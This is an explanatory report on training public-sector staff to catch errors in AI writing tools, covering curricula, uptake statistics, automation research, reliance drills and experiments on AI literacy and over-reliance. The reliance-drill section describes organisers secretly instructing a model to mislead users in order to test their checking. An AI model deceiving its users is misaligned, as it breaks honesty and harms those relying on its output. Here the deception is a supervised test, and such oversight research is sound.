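The first four rows largely match the British Columbia checklist, which also includes looking for contradictions within a long output and for links that don't work. Neither the checklist nor the fact-checking procedure in the US course specifically includes comparing a rewritten text with the original. A reviewer could look up every name and number and still miss a reversed comparison like the one in the student essay on self-driving cars, because that comparison contained no fact to look up.

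Comparing versions takes longest with summaries, because the original may be 40 pages long. A practical approach is to first find the passage behind each claim in the summary, then go through the original's headings and conclusions for anything important the summary leaves out. Users should learn that this last step is difficult if they haven't read the original.

Government Communications also suggests asking Assist to critique its own output. This can help users see other perspectives or spot a weak argument, but it doesn't verify the output, because the critique comes from the same model. Users still have to look up references that the critique doesn't flag.

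### What managers need to learn

Managers decide how much time people have and what they expect from the tool, so training only users would leave some causes of error unaddressed. Government Communications held separate sessions for team leaders, which covered how language models work, the uses and limits of Assist, and ways to fit it into a team's work, with time for questions. One aim was to give leaders realistic expectations. The toolkit illustrates unrealistic ones with Robert, a head of team who cuts staff because he assumes an AI assistant can do their work. The remaining staff have to manage both the tool and the tasks it can't do, and they don't feel able to tell him.

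The toolkit also sets out three conditions for anyone who reviews AI output: enough expertise to judge it, enough time to do so, and the authority to challenge it. Training can help with expertise, but only managers can provide the time and authority.

Government Communications estimates that the average user saves about three hours a week with Assist. At three minutes per check, that is enough time to check 60 references, figures or quotations. A press officer who handles several fact-heavy documents a week could need all of it for checking, unless she already allowed for that when she estimated her saving. Government Communications also warns that people often overestimate the time they save, and supplements its surveys with timed tasks. A manager who gives staff three hours of extra work as soon as they get an account may therefore be taking away the time they need for checking.

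Government Communications' one-page sheet, *Assist for senior leaders*, asks leaders to protect time for experimenting with AI and to remind staff that subject experts must review all output. It does not ask them to protect time for that review, though this would be simple to add.

Managers could do a separate exercise in which they check a typical document in full, time the check, and use the result to set their team's deadlines. They would also name someone to review specialist claims and confirm that this person can stop publication. To pass, a manager would need a deadline that includes the measured checking time and a named reviewer who agrees that they have this authority. Government Communications also advises leaders to praise people for using the tool safely, for example when they mention that they fact-checked the output, although managers can more easily notice who uses the tool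 most.

### What the team measured

The Assist team's May 2025 results are impressive as measures of uptake. Seventy per cent of all government communicators had completed the course, targeted interventions had raised completion by 180%, and users' confidence in using AI at work had risen by 23%.

About 4,500 of 6,500 people (70%) had taken the course, but they were not necessarily all using the tool. According to the same guide, over 50% of communicators had used Assist.

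The 180% increase comes from a much smaller comparison than its place among the headline results suggests. The team compared the share of people who completed the course in the week before a reminder email with the share in the week after it. The share became 2.8 times as large, which could be a rise from 5% to 14% or from 20% to 56%. The email stressed how easy and useful the training was, but there was no comparison group, so the wording may have worked or people may have just needed a reminder. In a footnote, the team calls the analysis "crude" and explains that it wanted to learn quickly.

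The 23% is based on users' ratings of their own confidence. *Accelerating content creation for government communicators*, a Cabinet Office case study, compares ratings from before and after people had both the training and the tool, so it can't separate the effect of the course from that of using Assist. Greater confidence also doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. A user might feel more confident because she has learned to check output, or because she no longer sees a need to.

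None of these figures measures whether users caught errors. The case study also reports that 88% of users apply Assist's output in their work, but that figure doesn't distinguish correct output from incorrect output.

Later publications have not filled the gap. In October 2025, Civil Service's *Government Communications scoop National AI Award* (2025) reported that the average user saves 3.5 weeks a year. OECD's *Government Communication Service Assist* (2026), a July 2026 entry in an international database of AI policies, puts use at over 90% of the profession but repeats the figure of over 70% for completed training. Both figures can't be current if nobody gets access without the course, so the training figure is probably left over from 2025. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* quotes an outside observer who attributes the tool's success partly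 to mandatory training and attention to human error, but this is an informed opinion, not a measurement.

Official assessors also rated the service green on all 14 points of the government's service standard in April 2025. Their report, *Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)*, includes optional advice to consider a long-term content designer, who could also judge the quality of Assist's output. That would help to monitor the model's errors, but not whether users notice them.

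The team could measure this with little extra work. Its evaluation plan already includes exercises that compare how long tasks take with and without Assist. If the team planted a few errors in the Assist drafts and compared people who had taken the course with people still waiting for it, the same exercises would give both reliance rates.

### The cost of making people train first

Requiring people to finish the course before they get the tool guarantees that every account holder has at least completed it, but it also loses some people. The Assist team tracked users from invitation to regular use and found that some dropped out at each step, including the training. Before the team rewrote its onboarding emails, 25% of people completed both the sign-up form and the course in the week it measured. Afterwards, 44% did, and some of the rest may have finished later.

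Government Communications suggests that people may drop out because they expect the mandatory steps to take too long. It recommends keeping the training short and telling people in advance how long it will take. Those who drop out may also be the ones who most need help. Many of the people who signed up for Assist already had experience and confidence with AI, so the team suspected that less confident colleagues were staying away. This happened at the sign-up form, before the course, so the course was not necessarily the cause, but a test at the next step could discourage the same people further.

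Someone who gives up on the course may go back to writing without AI, which takes longer but adds no risk of hallucinations. Or she may paste her notes into a public chatbot, where she has no training, nobody monitors what she does, and the organisation loses control of the notes. Government Communications warns that a person who privately uses an AI tool for a report and doesn't check it is likely to go unnoticed until the problem becomes a crisis. The team has not published how many people who left the Assist process turned to public chatbots, so the size of the risk is unknown. An organisation could find out with a short anonymous survey of everyone who started the course but didn't finish it.

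There are also options between a long course and open access. Experienced users could start with the access test, which would take perhaps 20 minutes, and skip the lessons if they pass. People with little confidence could have a session with a trainer and practise on sample documents in the approved tool before the test. The organisation would still withhold real documents until they pass.

Requiring training before access seems worthwhile for a tool that helps to write public information, because new users would otherwise publish their first AI-assisted texts when they have the least experience of how the tool fails. But its value depends on what the course makes people do. If the course consists of slides and an easy quiz, some people will still drop out and some may use the tool without approval, while the organisation gains little more than a record of attendance.

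## What should training cover once the tool is in use, when it changes and when it is withdrawn?

A user who passes the access test in January may approve several thousand of the tool's edits by December, most of them correct. During that year the vendor may replace the model, an error may reach the public, and the organisation may switch the tool off temporarily or permanently. The course she took before her first login can't prepare her for all of this, and she will have forgotten some of what it taught.

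The table continues the curriculum through the last four stages of the lifecycle. As before, the thresholds are examples.

| Stage | Learning aim | Exercise | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Keep checking a tool that is usually right, and keep the skill of writing without it | Every three months, review 12 edits with the sources to hand, of which anything from three to nine are wrong. Once a month, write one short document without the tool | Accept at most one wrong edit and reject at most one right one. A colleague finds no error of substance in the unaided document |
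| Change of model or features | Find out which old habits of checking still fit | Trainers run the 20 pilot documents through the new version and log its errors. Users then review 12 edits, six of them with errors from the new log | Reject at least five of the six wrong edits and accept at least five of the six right ones |
| Incident | Report an error, correct it, find its copies and learn why nobody caught it | Starting from one approved document with an invented reference, write the report and search ten other documents, two of which contain the same reference | Send a complete report the same day, find both copies and name the step at which the check failed |
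| Withdrawal | Finish current work and do the task another way | Twice a year, the team works for half a day with the tool switched off | The team meets its urgent deadlines, and every unfinished draft has its original and its sources attached |

The number of wrong edits in the three-monthly test varies because users would otherwise soon learn that half are always wrong.

### Checking a tool that is usually right

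The main difficulty in daily use is that checking seldom finds anything. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the same difficulty for people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Managers often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

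Reading a draft is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply here. But the log is clearly similar to the box a user ticks to confirm that she has checked her sources. A better record would include the sentence from the source that supports each important claim, which she can't paste in without opening the source. She can also check the riskiest content first, while she is fresh, and the wording last.

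### What a new model makes obsolete

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) advises teams in public bodies to reassess risks when the underlying model changes. It also recommends that they keep training material up to date and set proficiency standards for users, but leaves each organisation to define those standards. Only some lessons from an access course will still apply after a change of model.

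| Lesson in the earlier course | What to do after the change |
|---|---|
| What the tool can't do | Test each limit again and delete those that no longer apply |
| Examples of typical errors | Replace them with errors from the new version |
| Prompts that work well | Try them again, since the new version may respond differently |
| What material may go into the tool | Review the rule if a new feature stores text or sends it somewhere else |
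| How to check references, quotations, figures and meaning | Keep |
| Who is responsible for the approved text | Keep |

Old examples of errors can mislead staff who treat them as a complete list. Someone who learned to look for invented references may relax when every reference turns out to be real, and miss that one of them doesn't support the sentence it follows.

Trainers should also be careful about announcing an improvement. Suppose the old version made serious errors in six of the 20 pilot documents and the new one makes them in three. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so trainers can't yet tell staff that serious errors have halved.

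When the tool really improves, users find it harder to keep checking its output, because they get less practice at finding errors and have less reason to expect them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. An employer who cancels refresher training because the new model is better would be doing the opposite.

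### Reviewing a long edit across many files

Newer features often let the tool change many documents at once. The official in the health ministry might ask it to update the name of a nursing scheme on 40 web pages and shorten each page by a fifth. She can no longer check the result by comparing two texts side by side.

Spot checks are as weak here as they are for references. If two of the 40 pages contain a serious error, a random sample of five pages will miss both about 76% of the time. Laban and colleagues found that in long editing jobs, models damaged documents through a few severe mistakes, with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

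Software that compares two versions of a file and marks every difference is more reliable, because it narrows the reading to what changed. The user could work in this order:

1. Before the edit, save a copy of every file and write down what should change and what must stay the same.
2. Afterwards, compare the list of changed files with the list she expected. A changed file that nobody asked for needs an explanation.
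3. Read the deletions before the additions, since a missing sentence leaves no odd wording behind.
4. Search all the files for the old name, and confirm that every figure, date and link in the originals is still there or is missing for a reason.
5. Approve the files in batches small enough to read in one sitting, and restore the saved copy of any file with a change she can't explain.

The comparison is less useful when the tool has rewritten a whole page, because the software will mark almost everything. It is therefore better to request the new name and the shortening as separate edits. The name edit should produce one small change per page, so anything larger will stand out.

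Asking a second model to do the review is risky. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who no longer understood code that an AI had built for them and became more dependent on AI to repair it. One student, when asked about verification, described consulting another model, which "kept giving similar answers". These are students' own accounts, with no measured error rates, but they suggest that users should stop and switch to smaller edits as soon as they can't explain what the last one did.

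### Reporting an error and learning from it

A useful error report lets someone else reproduce the error. It should contain the approved text, the source that contradicts it, the prompt, the tool version, the date, and everywhere the text went. The user should then correct the text, tell anyone who relied on it, and search for copies using the wrong wording. After that, she should check other documents that colleagues produced with the same prompt or version.

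The next task is to find where the check failed, because each failure needs a different remedy. A user who never doubted the text may need a lesson on that kind of error, and one who checked it badly needs practice. If a user had no time to check, the manager needs to change the deadline.

Trainers can then remove the names and add the error to the next quarterly test. Staff also need a way to report errors without fear of a reprimand, or they may quietly correct the page and leave uncorrected copies in circulation. The toolkit recommends confidential channels for raising problems with AI systems.

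The UK government also classifies telling users that they are responsible for verifying outputs as a way of transferring the risk of poor accuracy, and training them to detect errors as a way of limiting it. An organisation that responds to an incident only by reminding staff of their responsibility transfers the risk to them without reducing it.

### Why unaided skill needs upkeep

People need to be able to write and summarise without the tool because they may lose access to it, and because judging its output takes much the same skill. Someone who can't tell which finding in a 40-page report matters most is unlikely to notice that the summary has left it out.

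Bainbridge argues that automation handles the normal running of a plant and leaves the operator to monitor it and take over when something goes wrong. Physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be inexperienced at running the plant when she has to take over. She is also likely to need more skill than average then, because the machine has just failed at something.

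She added that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that skill. Classroom teaching can't easily replace it, because without practical exercises people won't understand or remember much of the theory. She proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, having them practice on a simulator.

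Unlike a plant operator, an editor works on something that doesn't change while she thinks, and Bainbridge herself observed that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But the argument that unused skills fade doesn't depend on time pressure, and two studies published since 2025 are relevant to it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group solved problems with the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar, and a control group worked without AI. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and receive one. After five to 12 problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem.

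| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group and control group | Skipped: AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% and 73% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7%, a difference that could be chance |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the gap. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not those in the AI group who had copied the answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI became available, and the gap shrank from 16 points to six.

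Results also varied with how people used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported that they mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two kinds of user may have differed in motivation, although they had scored similarly beforehand.

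The experiments support the conclusion that people who get answers from an AI gain less from the time they spend on a task and may give up sooner when the AI is taken away, but they don't measure the loss of a long-held skill. The session lasted about 15 minutes, the test followed immediately and pay didn't depend on the answers. The control group had also just practised on the earlier problems, so part of the gap may be due to practice that the AI group missed.

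The second study lasted longer but was less well controlled. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, recruited 105 people and analysed the 67 who completed three sessions over a month and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines, each with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and afterwards judged new headlines with pictures alone.

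Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than just before using it. But on the new items at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but both measurements were taken right after a conversation with the chatbot.

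Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is the better measure of lasting skill, because tiredness or short-term dependence could explain why people did worse at the end of a session. Accuracy at the start fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so it may not have fallen at all. No group did the task for a month without AI, so Rani and colleagues can't establish that the chatbot caused either decline.

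The researchers' firmest result is that a month of work with the chatbot did not make people measurably better at doing the task without it. Yet they classed 27% of participants as having begun sceptical and become confident in the AI, often crediting it with teaching them to detect fakes. An employer therefore can't assume that staff learn to write or check by using the tool, even if the staff believe they do.

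Neither team studied editing or tested whether regular unaided practice prevents a decline. The case for doing one document a month without the tool rests on Bainbridge's reasoning and on how little time it takes, perhaps an hour. Users could also write their own draft first and ask the tool for comments on it. The more successful participants in the fraction experiment used their chatbot in a similar way, though that may not be why they succeeded.

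### Working without the tool

The toolkit recommends that organisations have backup systems and procedures to bypass or switch off an AI system, and review them regularly. It lists difficulty returning to manual work as one possible harm of long-term dependence. The curriculum's half-day exercise would reveal such difficulties while the team can still switch the tool back on.

Staff need to know where the originals and templates are, who can do each task by hand and which deadlines will have to move. Time is likely to be the largest problem. If each user saves about three hours a week, as Government Communications estimates for Assist, a team of ten loses about 30 hours of work a week when the tool is withdrawn. A manager who has already filled those hours will have to drop some work, or staff may turn to a public chatbot.

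Unfinished drafts need particular care because the person who finishes one may not know which sentences came from the model and which from a source. Before access ends, each user should attach the original and the sources to every open draft and mark what they have not verified. Whoever takes over also needs time to read this material. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

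### The reliance drill

Scheduled tests share a weakness, which is that people know they are taking one. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting errors in the output that people receive during ordinary work. Their drill has five steps:

1. **Choose the error.** It must be hard enough to reveal careless checking and serious enough to matter. It should also be one that the person would have avoided when working alone.
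2. **Assess the risk.** An unannounced drill in real work is the most realistic, and one in a separate training system is the safest. The less certain the organisers are that they can stop the error in time, the more they should favour the training system.
3. **Run the drill.** The organisers alter the output by hand, or give the model a hidden instruction to mislead. A user who recognises and rejects the error passes. A user who accepts it fails, and the organisers stop her and flag her as possibly over-reliant.
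4. **Look for harm.** They confirm that the error went no further, tell the user what happened and watch for anxiety or excessive suspicion of the tool.
5. **Respond to failure.** The first response is a warning. People who keep failing take a course on methods such as checklists. If many people fail, the organisation changes its process or, in the extreme case, removes the AI.

Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small medical error, and the system would stop her from sending that draft. She could suspend these drills when a patient needed an urgent reply.

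At that frequency, a doctor who handles 50 drafts a week would meet a planted error about every 20 weeks. One result is little evidence of how carefully she reviews, because someone who catches 80% of such errors still fails one drill in five. Retraining everyone who fails once would therefore include many careful reviewers. This supports starting with a warning, and judging a team on its pooled results before judging individuals.

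A drill measures only over-reliance, so the organisers also need to record how often a user rejects correct output. They must choose errors to suit what each user knows. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the user would solve better alone, which is narrower than accepting any wrong output. A press officer who misses an obscure error in nursing law may lack the knowledge to catch it, and in that case the miss would not count as over-reliance under their definition.

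The closest existing practice to the proposed drills is the phishing simulation, in which companies send their own staff fake scam emails. The proposal has not been tested in a trial. Hunter and colleagues outline an experiment with about 150 medical students in three groups, who would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. Until someone runs this experiment or a similar one, employers who adopt drills will be using an untested method.

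### Consent, trust and escaped errors

Only the timing of a drill needs to be secret. Fully secret drills would be hard to defend to staff, so an employer can announce the programme in advance and explain what it will record, who will see the results and what happens after a failure. It can also let people opt out of drills in live work and take the test in a training system. Those who opt out may differ from those who stay in, so the drill results would describe only those who stayed in. Keeping individual results out of performance reviews would make it easier for staff to agree to the drills. It would also reduce the temptation to use an unmonitored chatbot, which Hunter and colleagues identify as a risk.

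Drills could also damage trust in the tool. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a related effect by giving 577 people an AI that generated diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors used it less.

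One planted error per thousand drafts adds far less than that. If the model already makes a mistake in one draft in 50, drills would raise the total by only 5%. Staff may still resent an error their employer introduced more than one the model made. The debrief should therefore make clear which error was planted and how often the real tool makes similar ones, so that staff don't dismiss the drill or start rejecting everything.

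The greatest danger is that a planted error gets into real use. Blocking the "send" button doesn't stop a user from copying a paragraph into another program, reading a figure out on the phone or saving the draft for a colleague. Secretly instructing the model to mislead the user adds to the risk, because the model may make an error that nobody chose, or several. The organisers should write each error themselves, record exactly where it is and reveal it as soon as the user accepts the text or closes the file. They should also avoid live drills in shared documents and in anything urgent. Drills involving drug doses belong in a training system, where the added safety justifies the small loss of realism.

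### How an employer can test its own training

Comparing staff before and after a course is an unreliable way to measure its effect, because the model, the workload and people's experience may all change in the meantime. A better method is to randomly choose half the staff to take the course now while the other half wait, then have both groups review the same edits a month later. The employer should count everyone in their assigned group, including those who never finished the course. Otherwise it would be comparing the more diligent members of one group with the whole of the other.

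If staff can't use the tool until they have taken the course, the waiting group could take the test in a practice copy. Or everyone could take the existing course, and a random half could get an additional exercise. This also suits an employer with a legal duty to train, because all staff still take the course.

Like the access test, this test needs to include correct output as well as incorrect output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) offers a model from AI-assisted writing. Its participants worked through five projects, three with planted errors and two without, so the researchers could calculate both reliance rates.

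The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose untrained staff accept 50% of planted errors, and the employer wants to detect a fall to 40%. Each person sees one planted error. The usual convention is a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits false alarms, with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The approximate number in each group is then:

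n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The first bracket contains the standard values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The second reflects how much individual results vary by chance in the two groups, and the divisor is the square of the difference the employer wants to detect. The employer needs about 385 people per group, or 770 in all.

Because the difference is squared, small effects take many more people to detect. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 people per group, while a fall from 60% to 30%, as in the first section's example, would take only 40.

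Planting more errors per person reduces the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss another. With ten errors per person and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, each group would need 108 people. Assigning whole teams to the course raises the number, because colleagues tend to work alike. With one error per person, teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 within teams, each group would need about 560 people. Both correlations are assumptions that a pilot could replace with measured values.

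A second test several months later is necessary to find out whether the effect lasts. It needs new errors of the same difficulty. If a fifth of staff leave or miss the second test, each group must begin with about 480 people to end with 385.

The employer also loses the comparison if the waiting group takes the course before the second test. Training teams in a random order over a year solves part of this problem. If every team takes the same test in the same month, the employer can compare teams that trained one month ago, teams that trained six months ago and teams still waiting. If the teams that trained six months ago accept as many errors as those still waiting, a yearly refresher would leave staff without the benefit of training for at least half of the year.

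## Does explaining how the tool fails stop people accepting wrong output?

Much of the training employers now require is explanation, perhaps followed by a quiz. Explanation would be enough if people accepted wrong output mainly because they didn't know the tool could be wrong. Few researchers have tested this by giving the explanation to only some people. In the experiments described here, people solved puzzles, worked on science problems or chatted with a persuasive agent, so the results apply to editing only by analogy.

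### Familiarity with AI and the effect of a course

Explaining how the tool fails might help, because people who know more about AI often seem to rely on it more sensibly. Puppart and Aru (2025) cite two examples in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Horowitz and Kahn found that, in decisions about national security, people with more background knowledge of AI were less prone to both over-reliance and under-reliance. Jacobs and colleagues studied clinicians choosing antidepressant treatments with AI recommendations. Those who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose in line with the AI than those who were "extremely familiar".

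An employer can't assume that a course would have the same effect. A clinician who is extremely familiar with machine learning may also know more statistics or have more confidence in her own judgement, and a 25-minute module wouldn't give her either. The sevenfold difference is in agreement with the AI, whether or not it was right, so it doesn't show that clinicians familiar with machine learning made fewer mistakes.

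Other correlations are less encouraging. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that people at all five levels of expertise in maths, logic and machine learning followed incorrect recommendations on a task they could usually do correctly alone, even though the information in front of them pointed to very low confidence in the system's answer. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which ChatGPT users who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance more than novices did. Overestimating your performance is different from over-relying on the tool, but people who think they have done well have little reason to check again.

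These comparisons can't separate what people know from who they are. An experiment can, if the researchers decide at random who gets the training.

### Four minutes of reading and eight puzzles

Puppart and Aru ran an experiment on this question in October 2024 with final-year students at Estonian secondary schools. One group read a general introduction to ChatGPT that listed its strengths. The other read the same introduction followed by an explanation of how the model predicts the next word, how to write prompts, and where it fails. The explanation included screenshots of real mistakes in logic and history, and a warning that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong. On average, students spent 0.9 minutes on the short text and 4.3 minutes on the long one.

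Everyone then tried eight puzzles from a maths competition for younger pupils. Beside each puzzle was a screenshot of a real ChatGPT answer, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Students could either use ChatGPT's answer or choose one of four other options.

| | With training (19 students) | Without (17 students) | Difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 48.7% | 55.9% | 7.2 points lower | 27 lower to 13 higher |
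| Under-reliance | 36.8% | 19.1% | 17.7 points higher | 2 to 33 higher |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published averages and the spread of the scores. The fall in over-reliance could easily be due to chance. The rise in under-reliance is harder to attribute to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

If the figures are taken at face value, the trained students became stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The untrained students accepted 81% of the right answers and 56% of the wrong ones, a difference of 25 percentage points. The trained students accepted 63% and 49%, a difference of 14 points. Hypothetical course A in the first section did better, because it left this difference unchanged.

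A sample of 36 can't show that the text failed to reduce over-reliance. The range includes a fall by half, from 56% to about 28%, and a rise to 69%. With this many students and this much variation between them, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true fall was at least about 28 points. Detecting a real fall of 7 points would take roughly 260 people in each group. Puppart and Aru call for larger studies but suggest that these would probably not find a large effect, although their own data don't exclude a fall by half, which would be large.

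The study's exclusions probably favoured the training. Of the 42 students who finished the questionnaire, it excluded five for reading the training text in under 30 seconds and one for rushing through the whole questionnaire. The first rule removed hasty readers from the trained group, about a fifth of those given the longer text. An employer testing its own course would have to count such people.

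### What the students did with wrong answers

Students could have spotted some of the errors by reading the working, without specialist knowledge or an outside source. In one puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT's calculation gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted the result. In another, it gave someone an age of 6 although the puzzle allowed only 3, 8, 12 and 14, and 21 students accepted that.

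Students rejected a wrong answer 69 times, but found the correct solution in only 22 of those cases (32%). Blind guessing among the four remaining options would be right 25% of the time. Many students therefore seem to have rejected the answer on suspicion, without working out what was wrong with it.

The trained students reported learning more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but hardly any more about its limitations and risks, the part of the text that should have protected them from accepting wrong output. Puppart and Aru think the students may have known about the limitations already. If so, they would have learned little from a lesson that mainly teaches doubt.

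The text also did not make students slower to decide. Both groups took about one and a half minutes per puzzle before accepting or declining ChatGPT's answer. Among all 36 students, those who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers, which Puppart and Aru interpret as a sign that fast thinking contributes to over-reliance. But students who took longer over the right answers also rejected more of them. Slower students may have been less inclined to use ChatGPT, so telling people to take their time would not necessarily improve their judgement.

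### When is extra suspicion worth its cost?

The training appears to have reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other, so its value depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much each mistake costs. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. Using Puppart and Aru's estimates, the change in the number of misjudgements per 100 outputs is:

17.7 × (1 − p) − 7.2 × p

The first term counts the additional right outputs that people reject, and the second counts the wrong outputs that they no longer accept. If both mistakes are equally serious, the training reduces total misjudgements only when p, the share of outputs that are wrong, is greater than 17.7 ÷ (17.7 + 7.2), or about 71%, and few people would keep using a tool that was wrong that often.

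However, the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. If accepting an error does k times as much harm as rejecting correct output, the training reduces total harm when k is greater than 2.46 × (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the share of output that is wrong and 2.46 is 17.7 divided by 7.2.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | How many times more an accepted error must cost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 10 |
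| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 47 |
| 1% | 244 |

Suppose an editing tool suggests 1,000 edits and 5% of them are wrong. At the untrained students' rates, a user would accept 28 of the 50 wrong edits and reject 182 of the 950 right ones. At the trained students' rates, she would accept 24 wrong edits and reject 350 right ones. She would therefore reject about four more wrong edits and 168 more right ones. If she spends a minute rewriting for each right edit she rejects, the tradeoff is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth at least 47 minutes of her time. Avoiding a wrong drug dose is easily worth that, but avoiding a clumsy phrase in a staff newsletter is not.

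The table also implies that general suspicion does more harm as the tool improves, because there are more right outputs to reject and fewer wrong ones to catch. ChatGPT's answers in the experiment came from GPT-4o, and newer models would get far more of these puzzles right.

These calculations are only illustrative because the estimates behind them are so imprecise. At the favourable ends of both ranges, over-reliance falls by 27 points and under-reliance rises by 2. If 5% of outputs were wrong, the training would then be worthwhile even if an error did only twice as much harm as a lost edit. At the unfavourable ends, the training would increase both over-reliance and under-reliance, so it would never be worthwhile. The calculations also assume that people who saw wrong answers half the time would behave the same way if they saw them one time in 20.

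The figure of 47 also should not be applied directly to editing, because students who rejected a right answer could not get that puzzle right. The researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. An editor who doubts a reference can look it up, find that it is real and keep it, losing a few minutes but no good text. The trade-off would be much milder for a course that led editors to check what they doubted.

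### Earlier texts that seemed to work

Two earlier experiments had given Puppart and Aru reason to expect a better result, though they describe both without giving sample sizes or effect sizes. Morrill and Noetel (2023) gave people a five-minute text on AI literacy and reported less over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You’d Better Stop!*, gave participants a short warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike those it has encountered before, and over-reliance fell significantly.

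Both experiments are several years old, and Puppart and Aru point out that people may trust the simulated AI systems in earlier research differently from a chatbot they know. The findings on over-reliance don't necessarily conflict with Puppart and Aru's, because the Estonian range includes a substantial fall. The findings on under-reliance are harder to reconcile, because Morrill and Noetel's text apparently helped people accept more correct advice, whereas the Estonian text made students reject more of it. The two texts took about the same time to read, so length doesn't explain the difference.

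### A two-hour workshop in a French school

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a much longer lesson, a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15. Pupils learned how language models generate text, why they make mistakes and why a fluent answer may be wrong, and they discussed faulty outputs as a class. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Because the workshop combined explanation with practice, any benefit could come from either.

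Two days later, the pupils worked with a chatbot on six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts contained the necessary details. The pupils did not know that the other three omitted important information and tended to produce generic or incomplete answers.

| | With workshop (76 pupils) | Without (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
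| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

This pattern is more promising than the one in Estonia. The trained pupils accepted fewer poor prompts and only slightly fewer good ones, and the difference for good prompts could be chance. Among pupils who had accepted the suggested prompts, the trained ones also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. But the researchers couldn't establish that the workshop reduced acceptance of poor prompts more than good ones, so it may just have made pupils more reluctant to accept prompts in general.

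Rejecting a suggestion unnecessarily can also lower pupils' scores. Untrained pupils scored 4.3 points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Trained pupils had no such loss, perhaps because they had practised writing prompts. People who learn only to distrust a suggestion may replace it with something worse.

The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because the timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. The groups gave similar answers about AI beforehand, but the researchers did not measure pupils' ability in science, and a stronger class might have asked more questions and scored higher anyway. Of the 162 pupils who initially took part, 27 went to the workshop but missed the test, and the researchers excluded another 19 who did not finish all six problems.

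Clerc and colleagues also analysed the results as if they had assigned each pupil separately, although pupils in the same class tend to work alike. If each class contributed 20 pupils and the correlation within a class was only 0.05, the difference in follow-up questions would still be convincing, but the differences in final scores and in the acceptance of poor prompts could be due to chance.

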